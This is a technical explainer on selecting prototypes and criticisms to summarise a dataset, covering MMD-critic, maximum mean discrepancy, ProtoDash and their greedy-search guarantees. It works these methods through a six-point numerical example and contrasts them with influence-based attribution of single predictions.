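# Prototypes and criticisms: summarising a dataset by example, compared with tracing one prediction to its training data

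## What the methods ask, and the ideas they share

Example-based explanation in machine learning uses actual data points, such as photographs or patient records, as the explanation. A machine learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes to fit a set of training examples. The training set and the finished model are usually far too large to read through, so researchers have developed ways to pick out a few examples worth seeing. One family of methods picks prototypes, which are typical data points, and criticisms, which are data points that the prototypes represent badly. Another family, per-prediction attribution, starts with a single output of a trained model and scores each training example by its effect on that output. Both can produce a similar-looking row of training examples, but the first family summarises the dataset, while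 the second helps explain one prediction.

### Three questions

The slides for *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) begin with someone who has just received a billion images and wonders what the data are like. Answering this question about the dataset requires the data, a measure of similarity, and a decision about how many examples to show, but no model.

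The model question is what a particular trained model treats as typical. In a talk on prototypes, Karolczak (2025) describes them as examples that help people understand what each class looks like to the model. Answering this question requires the trained model as well as the data, so the answer may differ between two models trained on the same data.

Tracing a prediction means finding which training examples produced it. Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits mistakes a slanted 7 for a 1. Someone fixing the model would want to know which training images contributed to the error. Influence functions, the best-known tool for this, estimate each training example's effect on the prediction without retraining the model.

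| Question | What goes in | What comes out | How many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset: what are these data like? | Data, similarity measure, number of examples | A small set of examples | One per dataset |
| Model: what does this model treat as typical? | Data, trained model, number of examples | A small set of examples | One per model |
| Prediction: which training examples produced this output? | Training data, trained model, one test input | A score for every training example | One per test input |

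The last column follows from the one on inputs. The calculations for the dataset and model questions use no test input, so their answers cannot vary with one, though they can still vary with the similarity measure and the number of examples someone chooses. The calculation for the prediction question does use a test input, so a training image of a slanted 1 may matter a great deal for the misread 7 and hardly at all for a picture of an 8. With 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, there are 600 million scores, one for each pair.

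*Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), distinguishes these kinds of example and adds another, the similar example, which is the training point closest to the test input. Similar examples are easy to confuse with influential ones, but closeness is a relation between two points, whereas influence depends on what happened in training. The survey also notes that one can look for the training examples that most influence the model in general, so influence doesn't always concern a single prediction.

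Other authors blur the distinction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) introduces prototypes as the training examples that best explain a decision, as if telling a person "you were classified like these cases". But the selection methods it then describes score a set of prototypes against the whole dataset, and their objectives don't include any decision. The description fits a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives a new point the label of its closest prototype, so that prototype is the reason for the label. For any other model, the closest prototype is only a similar example and may have had little to do with the output.

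### Density, kernels and the distance between averages

A region is dense when many data points lie close together in it, and sparse when few do. Prototypes usually come from dense regions and criticisms from sparse ones, so both depend on how closeness is measured. The measure is a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$.

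Not every similarity score qualifies. A kernel must also act as an inner product, meaning that some feature map $\phi$ turns each point into a vector (possibly an infinitely long one) such that

$$k(x,y)=\langle \phi(x),\phi(y)\rangle .$$

This works exactly when $k$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) recounts in its background material. Positive semidefinite means that $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jk(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative, for any points $x_i$ and weights $c_i$. This sum is the squared length of the vector $\sum_i c_i\phi(x_i)$, so it cannot be negative.

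The reason for going to this trouble is that vectors have averages, while photographs and sentences have no sensible ones. The average of a dataset $X=\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ in feature space is

$$\mu_X=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(x_i),$$

which *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds* (2026) likens to a centroid. Nobody has to compute $\phi$ to use it. The inner product of $\mu_X$ with $\phi(x)$ is

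$$\langle\mu_X,\phi(x)\rangle=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(x,x_i),$$

the average similarity of $x$ to the data. It is large where many data points lie near $x$ and small where few do, so it serves as a measure of density. With a Gaussian kernel it is, up to a constant factor, the kernel density estimate that statisticians use as a smooth replacement for a histogram.

Now take a second set $S=\{s_1,\dots,s_m\}$, for instance some candidate prototypes. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between $X$ and $S$ is the distance between their two averages. Squaring it and multiplying out gives

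$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,S)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac2{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,s_j)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,s_j).$$

The data-to-data term is the same whatever prototypes are chosen. The middle term is twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, and it is subtracted, so the discrepancy shrinks when the prototypes sit in dense regions. The prototype-to-prototype term grows when the prototypes resemble each other, which penalises near-duplicates.

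The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest difference between a function's average over $X$ and its average over $S$, among all functions of length at most 1 in the kernel's function space.

### Six points on a line

The points 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12 make a dataset small enough to do by hand. There is a cluster of three, a pair, and one point on its own. Let the kernel be

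$$k(x,y)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|x-y|}{2}\right),$$

so that identical points score 1, points one unit apart score 1/2, and points two or more units apart score 0.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **1** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **2** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
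| **7** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **12** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |

The average is highest at 1, in the middle of the cluster, and lowest at 12. Every point's similarity to itself adds 1/6 to its average, and at 12 the other points add nothing.

For this kernel, the feature map $\phi(x)$ can be drawn as a box of width 2 and height $1/\sqrt2$ centred on $x$. Two boxes whose centres are a distance $d<2$ apart overlap over a length $2-d$, and their inner product is half of that, $1-d/2$, which is the kernel. Averaging the boxes for a dataset gives a stack that is tall where the points are close together, and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is the squared difference in height between two such stacks, added up along the line. More generally, according to *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), the usual squared-gap distance between two kernel density estimates is a special case of MMD.

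Compare two candidate summaries, $\{0,1\}$ and $\{1,6\}$. The data-to-data term is the mean of the whole table, 9/36 = 1/4. The points 0 and 6 have the same average similarity to the data, so the middle term is also the same for both candidates, $2\times\frac12\left(\frac14+\frac13\right)=\frac7{12}$. They differ only in how much the two chosen points resemble each other:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,\{0,1\})=\frac14-\frac7{12}+\frac34=\frac5{12},\qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2(X,\{1,6\})=\frac14-\frac7{12}+\frac12=\frac16 .$$

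The pair that reaches into both groups wins, because 0 mostly repeats what 1 already covers.

The discrepancy can change greatly with the kernel. With $k(x,y)=xy$, the feature of a point is the number itself, and MMD reduces to the gap between two ordinary means. The six points have mean 14/3, as do $\{1,6,7\}$ and the three points it leaves out, $\{0,2,12\}$. Both subsets are therefore perfect summaries under this kernel, with a discrepancy of zero, while the overlapping-box kernel gives 5/36 for each. Kernels that don't miss differences between distributions in this way are called "characteristic", and the Gaussian kernel is one of them. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) states that, for these kernels, the distance is zero if and only if the two distributions coincide. When the distributions differ, the size of the discrepancy still depends on the kernel.

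### Where the ideas come from

Choosing real data points to represent a dataset is older than its use in explanation. The familiar clustering method k-means summarises each cluster by the mean of its members, which need not be a data point and may not exist at all if the data are not vectors. Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering*, recall that Kaufman and Rousseeuw proposed the name "medoid" in 1987 for the object with the lowest total dissimilarity to the others in its cluster. They wanted clustering that would work on any table of dissimilarities, including subjective judgments. In the notation of *OneBatchPAM* (2025), with $k$ now standing for a number of points and not a kernel, the k-medoids problem is to choose a set $M$ of $k$ data points that minimises

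$$\sum_{i=1}^n\min_{m\in M}d(x_i,m),$$

the total distance from each point to its nearest medoid.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. Kaufman and Rousseeuw's algorithm, Partitioning Around Medoids, looks for a good set instead. It first adds medoids one at a time, always taking the point that lowers the total most, and then swaps medoids for other points as long as a swap lowers the total further. On the six points with two medoids, 2 and 6 tie as the best first medoid, each with a total of 22. Starting from 2, the algorithm adds 7, which lowers the total to 9, then swaps 2 for 1 and stops at $\{1,7\}$ with a total of 8. The pair $\{1,6\}$ has a total of 9, because 12 is further from 6 than from 7. MMD with the box kernel gives both pairs the same score, 1/6, because at that range 12 has no similarity to either 6 or 7.

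The field's psychological argument comes from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by going back to similar old ones. Poché and colleagues list its standard steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise that as needed, and retain whatever may help next time. Because it starts from a new problem, its form is closer to the prediction question than to the dataset question. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014) applied the idea to whole datasets, using a statistical model that learns clusters and a "quintessential" observation for each. The 2016 slides cite research on how firefighters reason from examples. They also cite research on people's tendency to over-generalise from examples, and give this as the reason for showing criticisms next to prototypes.

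The word "criticism" comes from statistics, where to criticise a model is to check whether it fits the data. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017), following the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, contrasts this with model comparison, which chooses between two or more models. The usual way to criticise a model is to choose a statistic, compute it on the data, and see how surprising the value would be if the model were true. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, wanted to spare the analyst the choice of statistic. They drew samples from a fitted model and measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the samples and the data. The function that achieves the maximum, called the witness function, shows where the two differ. Its value at each point is the average similarity to one set minus the average similarity to the other.

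In one experiment, Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light and drew 1,000 points from it. The MMD test rejected the fit (p < 0.001), and the witness function showed that the model put too little probability in the centre and too much on either side. They then refitted the distribution without the two outliers. The p-value rose to about 0.5 even though the new model fitted the outliers very badly, because two points out of 66 barely change a kernel average. They do not count this as a failure, since a test that responds to too many kinds of discrepancy would have little power to detect any of them, but it means that a small MMD is no evidence that a summary has captured the rare cases.

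Kim and colleagues say Bayesian model criticism motivated their method, MMD-critic. They replaced the fitted model with a set of prototypes and used "criticism" to mean a data point where the prototypes and the data differ. Influence also has roots in model checking. Lloyd and Ghahramani's first example of model checking is Cook's distance, which measures how much the fitted values of a linear regression change when the analyst drops one observation.

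### Selection with and without the model

Model-agnostic selection, in the strict sense, uses only the data and a similarity fixed in advance. Model-specific selection uses something computed from the trained model, such as its gradients, internal features or confidence. The same formula can be used for both. *TraNCE* (2025) applies the MMD-critic objective to the feature maps of an image classifier, so its prototypes depend on what that network has learned. Poché and colleagues similarly note that distances between raw inputs describe the data, while distances in a network's hidden layers also reflect the model. Kim and colleagues left model-based similarity for later work and suggested the Fisher kernel, which treats two points as similar when they would shift a fitted model's parameters in similar directions.

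The literature uses the term "model-agnostic" inconsistently. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes model-agnostic methods as those that ignore the inside of a model and study how its outputs change as the inputs change. It lists prototypes and criticisms among these methods, although selecting them requires no model outputs, and classes influential training examples as model-specific. So "model-agnostic" may mean that a method works with any model or that it uses no model, and only a method that uses no model is guaranteed to give the same examples if somebody replaces the model.

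Some cases fall in between. Kim and colleagues compared photographs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an existing neural network computes from each image. If the model under study is a different network, the selection is still model-agnostic with respect to it, but it relies on a similarity measure learned from data.

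## Showing typical and atypical examples: the MMD-critic method

MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, summarises a dataset with prototypes and criticisms. It first searches for prototypes that make the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them and the data small. It then searches for criticisms, which are data points where the distribution of the prototypes still differs from that of the data. Neither search uses the model under study. The user supplies the data, a kernel, and the number of prototypes and criticisms to show.

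### The case for criticisms

People who see a few examples use them to guess what the rest are like. Kim and colleagues argue that people tend to overgeneralise in this way, and prototypes alone do little to prevent it. A prototype usually comes from a dense region of the data, so a set of prototypes shows the common patterns but not where they end. For example, if most photographs in a collection show brown dogs standing still, the prototypes may all show the same thing, and a viewer couldn't tell from them whether the collection contains anything else. Kim and colleagues argue that people also need to see what the prototypes fail to capture if they want an accurate mental model of a dataset.

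Adding prototypes will eventually cover the rare cases, but it may take many. Suppose 97 of 100 points are nearly identical, and the other 3 are nearly identical to each other but nothing like the 97. Similarity is then about 1 within a group and 0 between groups. If every prototype comes from the large group, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is $2\times0.03^2=0.0018$. Moving one of $m$ prototypes to the small group changes it to $2(1/m-0.03)^2$, which is lower only if $1/m$ is below 0.06. The best summary therefore includes no point from the small group until there are 17 prototypes.

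The delay comes from equal weights. *SPOT* (2021) points out that MMD-critic gives each of its $m$ prototypes the weight $1/m$. With ten prototypes, one from the small group would stand for a tenth of the data, although the group makes up only 3% of it. Leaving the group out matches the proportions more closely, which is what MMD measures, but it doesn't help a viewer who needs to know that the group exists.

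Whether criticisms do help people is an empirical question, which Kim and colleagues took up in a small pilot study.

### Choosing the prototypes

Gao, Jitkrittum and Szabó each presented the paper in 2017, in slides that keep its title, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, and between them they set out the method and most of its proof. The aim is to choose a set $S$ of $m$ data points that minimises $\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,S)$. The data-to-data term of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is the same for every choice of $S$, so one can subtract $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ from it and maximise what remains:

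$$J(S)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^n k(x_i,x_j)-\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,S)=\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j).$$

Jitkrittum calls the two remaining terms "relevancy", which rewards prototypes in dense regions, and "redundancy", which penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Redundancy is an average that includes each prototype's similarity to itself. If self-similarity is 1, a single prototype has a redundancy of 1, while ten prototypes with nothing in common have a redundancy of 0.1. The score therefore tends to rise as $S$ grows, even when the viewer learns little from the added points.

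Checking every possible set is out of the question. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 points from 1,000. MMD-critic uses a greedy search instead:

1. Start with no prototypes.
2. For each data point not yet in $S$, compute the score that $S$ would have with that point added.
3. Add the point that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $S$ has $m$ points.

Choosing 10 prototypes from 1,000 points this way requires computing 9,955 scores. The table of similarities is more demanding because it has $n^2$ entries for $n$ points, or $10^{18}$ for the billion images in the authors' opening example. They mention distributed algorithms as a way to handle larger datasets.

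In the six-point example, the search runs on the points 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12 with the kernel $\max(0,1-|x-y|/2)$. The data-to-data term is 1/4, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2=1/4-J$. The table gives the score $J$ that results from adding each point.

| Point | Added to the empty set | Added to {1} | Added to {1, 6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | −1/6 | 1/9 |
| 1 | **−1/3** | in the set | in the set |
| 2 | −1/2 | −1/6 | 1/9 |
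| 6 | −1/2 | **1/12** | in the set |
| 7 | −1/2 | **1/12** | 1/9 |
| 12 | −2/3 | 0 | **1/6** |

The search selects the point 1 first because it has the highest average similarity to the data. This gives an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of 7/12, or 0.583. The points 6 and 7 tie for the next selection, while 0 and 2 score lower because they are similar to 1, which is already selected. Selecting 6 reduces $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ to 1/6, or 0.167.

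If the user asks for a third prototype, the search selects the isolated point, 12, and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ falls to 1/12. Both main groups already have a prototype, so another point from either would be partly redundant.

Checking all the alternatives shows that no set of one, two or three points has a lower discrepancy than the set of the same size that greedy search finds here. This isn't guaranteed in general, because greedy search can't go back on a choice. At three points, the set $\{0,2,6\}$ ties with the greedy set, with an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of 1/12. It has two prototypes for the cluster of three and none for 12. The search never evaluates this set because it has already chosen 1.

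### Choosing the criticisms

With the prototypes fixed, MMD-critic computes the witness function that Lloyd and Ghahramani used to check models. For a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes, its value at a point $x$ is

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(x,x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j).$$

A positive value means that the data distribution is denser around $x$ than the prototype distribution, and a negative value means the opposite. The criticisms are the points, other than the prototypes, with the largest absolute values.

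| Point | Prototype {1} | Prototypes {1, 6} | Prototypes {1, 6, 12} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 2 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 6 | 1/4 | prototype | prototype |
| 7 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 12 | 1/6 | **1/6** | prototype |

With prototypes 1 and 6, the criticism is 12, where the witness value is 1/6, or 0.167. The witness is zero at 0, 2 and 7, so the prototypes represent those points as heavily as the data do. The formula also works with prototypes chosen by other methods. For example, the k-medoids pair $\{1,7\}$ gives the same criticism.

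The status of 12 depends on how many prototypes the user asks for. With one prototype, 12 has the smallest absolute witness value of the five remaining points, so it would be the last choice as a criticism. With two it is the criticism, and with three it is a prototype. The candidates for criticism are then 0, 2 and 7, which are ordinary members of their groups. The method returns as many criticisms as the user requests, even if none of the remaining points is unusual, so it makes sense to look at the witness values as well as the points.

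Using the absolute value can also favour points close to a prototype. With 1 as the only prototype, its neighbours 0 and 2 tie with 6 and 7 for the highest score. They score highly because the single prototype carries all the weight and so overstates how dense the data are around it. A wider kernel makes this worse. If similarity falls to zero at a distance of 8 instead of 2, the greedy search picks 2 and 7 as prototypes. The witness is then −0.146 at 6 and 0.083 at 12, so the criticism is 6, which is one unit from a prototype, and the isolated point 12 ranks second.

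Kim and colleagues' definition allows this, since criticisms are the points where the two distributions differ most, in either direction. But a viewer who reads "criticism" as "something the prototypes missed" would misunderstand why 6 is there. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes criticisms as the points with the largest values of the witness function, without the absolute value. Under that rule, 12 would be the criticism with either kernel, so an implementer can get different criticisms depending on which rule they use.

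If the user wants several criticisms, the highest-scoring points may be near-copies of one another. MMD-critic therefore adds a term for diversity and chooses the set $C$ that maximises

$$\sum_{l\in C}|f(x_l)|+\log\det K_{C,C},$$

where $K_{C,C}$ is the table of similarities among the chosen criticisms. For two criticisms with self-similarity 1 and similarity $s$ to each other, the determinant is $1-s^2$. Its logarithm is 0 when the two have nothing in common and falls without limit as they become identical.

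With 1 again as the only prototype, we now choose two criticisms. Points 6 and 7 have witness values of 1/4 each, but their similarity is 1/2, so the pair scores $0.5+\log 0.75=0.212$. The pair 6 and 12 scores 0.417, despite the lower witness value at 12, because the two points are unrelated. The diversity term also solves the problem of the groups of 97 and 3 points. Even with a single prototype, two criticisms from the same group would be so alike that the logarithm would be too negative for the pair to be chosen, so one criticism must come from the group of 3.

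The formula has no adjustable weight to balance diversity against the witness values. When similarities lie between 0 and 1, a witness value can't exceed 1 in absolute value, but the logarithm has no lower limit, so the diversity term outweighs the witness values for close neighbours. Jitkrittum lists the effect of removing the diversity term as an open question.

### The 63% guarantee and its condition

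Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for the greedy search, based on a theorem that Jitkrittum credits to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978). The theorem concerns any score $F$ on sets with three properties. It is normalised, meaning that the empty set scores 0. It is monotone, so adding a point never lowers the score. And it is submodular, so a point adds less the more points are already there. Formally, for all sets $U$ and $V$,

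$$F(U\cup V)+F(U\cap V)\le F(U)+F(V).$$

For such a score, the greedy set of $m$ points achieves at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the highest score possible with up to $m$ points.

Suppose the best set of $m$ points scores $B$. Because the score is monotone, adding all of those points to the current selection at any stage would bring the score to at least $B$. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $m$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of its original size, which is less than $1/e$. If the search started from zero, the original gap was $B$, so the final score is at least $(1-1/e)B$. Gao adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP.

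The score $J$ doesn't have these properties for every kernel. Kim and colleagues prove them for kernels with no negative similarities, where each point has the same similarity $k^*$ to itself, and where the similarity between any two different points satisfies

$$k(x_i,x_j)\le\frac{k^*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}.$$

They also require each point's similarity to itself to exceed the sum of its similarities to all the others, a condition that follows from this inequality. For $n=1{,}000$ the denominator is 1,001,997,997, so no two points may have a similarity above about one billionth of $k^*$. With a Gaussian kernel, the closest two points in the dataset would have to be at least about 5.5 times as far apart as two points with a similarity of one half.

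Jitkrittum and Szabó both note that a Gaussian kernel can always meet the condition if the points are distinct, because raising $\gamma$ pushes every similarity between different points towards zero. But the method relies on those similarities to tell which points are typical, and when they are this small it has almost nothing to go on. If they are capped at one billionth in a dataset of 1,000 points, the average similarity to the data is at most one part in a million higher at the densest point than at the sparsest. A reviewer whose comments NIPS published with *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) wrote that the proofs cover "a wide range of practically salient conditions", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

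The ceiling is so low partly because it covers prototype sets as large as the whole dataset. In Szabó's derivation, it depends on the number of prototypes $m$, and the cubic expression is the case where $m = n$. For sets of 10 points out of 1,000, the ceiling is about $k^*/1{,}400$. A kernel under that ceiling would still carry some information about density, but much less than a useful kernel normally does.

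There is another difficulty, at the empty set. The formula for $J$ divides by the number of prototypes, so it has no value when there are none, and one has to be assigned. According to Jitkrittum and Szabó, the value is zero, and the constant data-to-data term in $J$ is there to make the score normalised. A calculation shows what follows. Take the limiting case where different points have no similarity at all, which satisfies the condition for any $n$. Each point's average similarity to the data is then $k^*/n$, from itself alone, and the redundancy of $m$ prototypes is $k^*/m$. So every set of $m$ prototypes scores

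$$J=k^*\left(\frac2n-\frac1m\right).$$

This is negative whenever $m$ is less than $n/2$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $k^*=1$, the score is −0.998 for one prototype and −0.098 for ten, and it reaches zero only at 500.

Adding the first prototype therefore lowers the score from 0 to −0.998, so $J$ is not monotone. Adding the second raises it by 0.5, so the returns increase at first instead of diminishing. The bound fails too. If the empty set counts as a candidate, it has the best score, 0, so the guarantee would require ten greedy prototypes to score at least 0. If only sets of ten count, the best score is −0.098, and 63% of that is −0.062, which no set of ten can reach. The greedy search isn't at fault, since all sets of ten are equally good in this case. Similarities below the one-billionth ceiling can raise $J$ by at most about two billionths, so the same holds for every dataset of 1,000 points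 that meets the condition, for any number of prototypes below 500.

A weaker guarantee holds for the improvement over the first prototype. In the limiting case, going from $m$ to $m+1$ prototypes adds $k^*/(m(m+1))$ to the score. This gain is always positive and shrinks as $m$ grows, and similarities below the ceiling are too small to change that, so the theorem applies from the first prototype onward. The greedy search therefore achieves at least 63% of the largest further improvement possible for any set of the same size that contains that prototype. The guarantee covers the gain in $J$, or equivalently the further fall in $\mathrm{MMD}^2$, but does not establish whether the first prototype was a good choice.

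The guarantee for criticisms is also incomplete, because the theorem requires a score that is monotone as well as submodular. The slides describe the sum of witness values and the log-determinant as submodular, and so suited to greedy search, but the log-determinant can make the total fall when a criticism is added. In the example with 1 as the only prototype, the criticism 6 scores 0.25 alone, and adding 7 lowers the total to 0.212.

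The prototypes can still be good when the kernel fails this condition. The six-point example breaks it by a wide margin, with similarities of 1/2 where the ceiling is 1/273, and the greedy search still found the best sets of one, two and three. Users can also compute $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ for the selected set and compare it with other sets of the same size. Kim and colleagues listed weaker conditions on the kernel as future work. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) later introduced ProtoDash, which learns a weight for each prototype and relies on a weaker form of submodularity.

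### Kernels with labels, and two breeds of dog

Kim and colleagues use two versions of the Gaussian kernel. The global kernel is the ordinary one, which compares any two points. The local kernel also looks at class labels, such as which digit an image shows, and sets the similarity to zero if the labels differ:

$$k_{\text{local}}(x_i,x_j)=\begin{cases}\exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2)&\text{if } y_i=y_j\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

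With the local kernel, a point's density counts only points in its own class, and prototypes from different classes are never redundant, even if they look alike. To apply this to the six-point kernel, suppose 0 and 1 have one label and the other four points have another. The similarity between 1 and 2 drops from 1/2 to 0. If the prototypes are still 1 and 6, the witness value at 2 rises from 0 to 1/6, the same value as at 12. The point 2 is now a candidate criticism because its neighbours belong to a different class, which could help someone notice if it were mislabelled.

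The local kernel needs labels but no trained model, so selection remains model-agnostic. A NIPS reviewer asked whether the local kernel would need the labels of the test images in a classification test. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that, with those labels, it would trivially get every answer right. The paper's test on handwritten digits therefore uses the global kernel to compare test images with the prototypes.

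The best-known illustration of the method, which Jitkrittum reproduces from the paper, uses photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories. MMD-critic compared the photographs by their embeddings, each 2,048 numbers long. For one breed, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph and two pictures of dogs in motion. For the other, they included two dogs in costumes, which the paper describes as unusual but potentially frequent.

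The criticisms show variation that someone could easily miss in a row of standard portraits. Black-and-white photography is a feature of the collection rather than the breed, but it is relevant because the aim is to describe the data. The evidence is thin, however, because the examples were judged reasonable by eye, and a different embedding might have picked out other pictures. Jitkrittum suggests measuring how much the embedding contributes.

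One of the NIPS reviewers objected that the criticism step looks like an ordinary outlier-detection method, and that the paper neither discusses the connection nor compares the two. The objection about the missing comparison is fair, and Kim and colleagues list human experiments comparing MMD-critic with outlier methods among their future work. But the two tasks differ. An outlier detector looks for points that are unusual in the data, regardless of what a viewer has already seen, so it would flag 12 in the six-point example every time. MMD-critic's choices depend on the prototypes. If the prototypes are 1 and 6, it flags 12, but if the only prototype is 1, its leading candidates include 6 and 7, which make up a third of the dataset and are not outliers.

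## Prototypes with weights, by coverage, and across datasets

MMD-critic weights every prototype equally and scores a set of prototypes by how closely their distribution matches that of the data. ProtoDash also matches distributions but lets the weights vary. Coverage methods instead require only that data points have a prototype nearby. All of these methods can work without the model under study.

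### ProtoDash: letting the weights vary

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, allow any weights except negative ones, which would be harder to interpret.

In the earlier example of 97 nearly identical points and 3 others, MMD-critic needed 17 prototypes before it included one from the small group. With free weights, two prototypes are enough. Weights of about 0.97 and 0.03 reduce the discrepancy almost to zero.

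Let $\mu_j$ be the average similarity of candidate $j$ to the data, and let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity between candidates $i$ and $j$. ProtoDash looks for weights $w_j\ge 0$, with at most $m$ of them above zero, that maximise

$$l(w)=\sum_j w_j\mu_j-\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jK_{ij}.$$

These are the relevancy and redundancy terms, now with weights. The squared discrepancy equals the constant data-to-data term minus $2l(w)$. Setting every chosen weight to $1/m$ gives MMD-critic's score, apart from a factor of 2.

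The search works as follows:

1. Start with no prototypes.
2. For each remaining candidate, compute the gradient $g_j=\mu_j-\sum_i K_{ji}w_i$, which is the rate at which the score would rise if candidate $j$ received a little weight.
3. Add the candidate with the largest gradient.
4. Refit the weights of all the prototypes so that they maximise $l(w)$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are $m$ prototypes, or until the score barely improves.

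The gradient is the witness function with fitted weights in place of $1/m$. The next prototype is therefore the point that the current prototypes under-represent most. MMD-critic might have chosen the same point as a criticism.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues also describe a slower method, ProtoGreedy, which refits the weights for every candidate before choosing one. ProtoDash refits them once per round, and in their experiments the two performed almost identically.

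The table shows the gradients for the six-point example.

| Point | At the start | After choosing 1 | After choosing 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 1 | **1/3** | chosen | chosen |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 6 | 1/4 | **1/4** | chosen |
| 7 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | **1/6** |

ProtoDash picks 1, 6 and 12, as MMD-critic did (6 and 7 tie for second place). These three points have no similarity to each other, so the best weight for each is its average similarity to the data, which gives 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6. The squared discrepancy is 7/144, or 0.049, compared with 0.083 for the same points with equal weights.

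The weights add up to 3/4, so they aren't shares of the data. The group around 1 makes up half the dataset, but its prototype gets a weight of 1/3 because 0 and 2 are only half similar to it. Gurumoorthy and colleagues leave making the weights sum to one for future work.

### A guarantee for any positive definite kernel

The 63% guarantee for MMD-critic required extremely small similarities and failed at the empty set. Free weights remove both problems. The score is zero when there are no prototypes, without any special convention. Adding a candidate can never lower the score, because the candidate can be given a weight of zero.

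But the score is no longer submodular. In the six-point example, adding 0 to $\{1\}$ raises the score by 1/216, while adding it to $\{1,2\}$ raises the score by 2/216, so the same point adds more to the larger set. This happens because a new prototype takes over some of its neighbours' weight. When 0 joins 1, the best weight for 1 falls from 1/3 to 5/18, which leaves 2 less well represented. If 2 is also a prototype, its own weight can make up for this.

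Weak submodularity limits how far returns can increase. It is defined using a ratio whose numerator is the sum of the gains from adding each new candidate to the current prototypes separately, and whose denominator is the gain from adding them all together. For a submodular score, this ratio is never below 1. Here, adding 0 and 2 separately to $\{1\}$ gains 1/216 each, and adding them together gains 3/216, so the ratio is 2/3. A score is weakly submodular if the lowest such ratio, $\gamma$, is above zero.

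Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ is above zero for any symmetric positive definite kernel. Here "positive definite" has the stricter meaning that $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jK_{ij}$ is positive unless every $c_i$ is zero. A Gaussian kernel meets this condition whenever the points are distinct. The condition makes the smallest eigenvalue of the similarity table positive, and the proof uses that eigenvalue to give $\gamma$ a positive lower bound.

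ProtoGreedy is guaranteed at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible score. For ProtoDash the fraction is

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{3c}{4C}\,\gamma\right).$$

In the proof, $c$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the similarity table for any small set of points, and $C$ can be taken as a point's similarity to itself. For three prototypes in the six-point example, $\gamma=2/3$, $c=0.293$ and $C=1$. These values guarantee at least 49% of the best score for ProtoGreedy and 14% for ProtoDash, although both find the best sets of one, two and three points.

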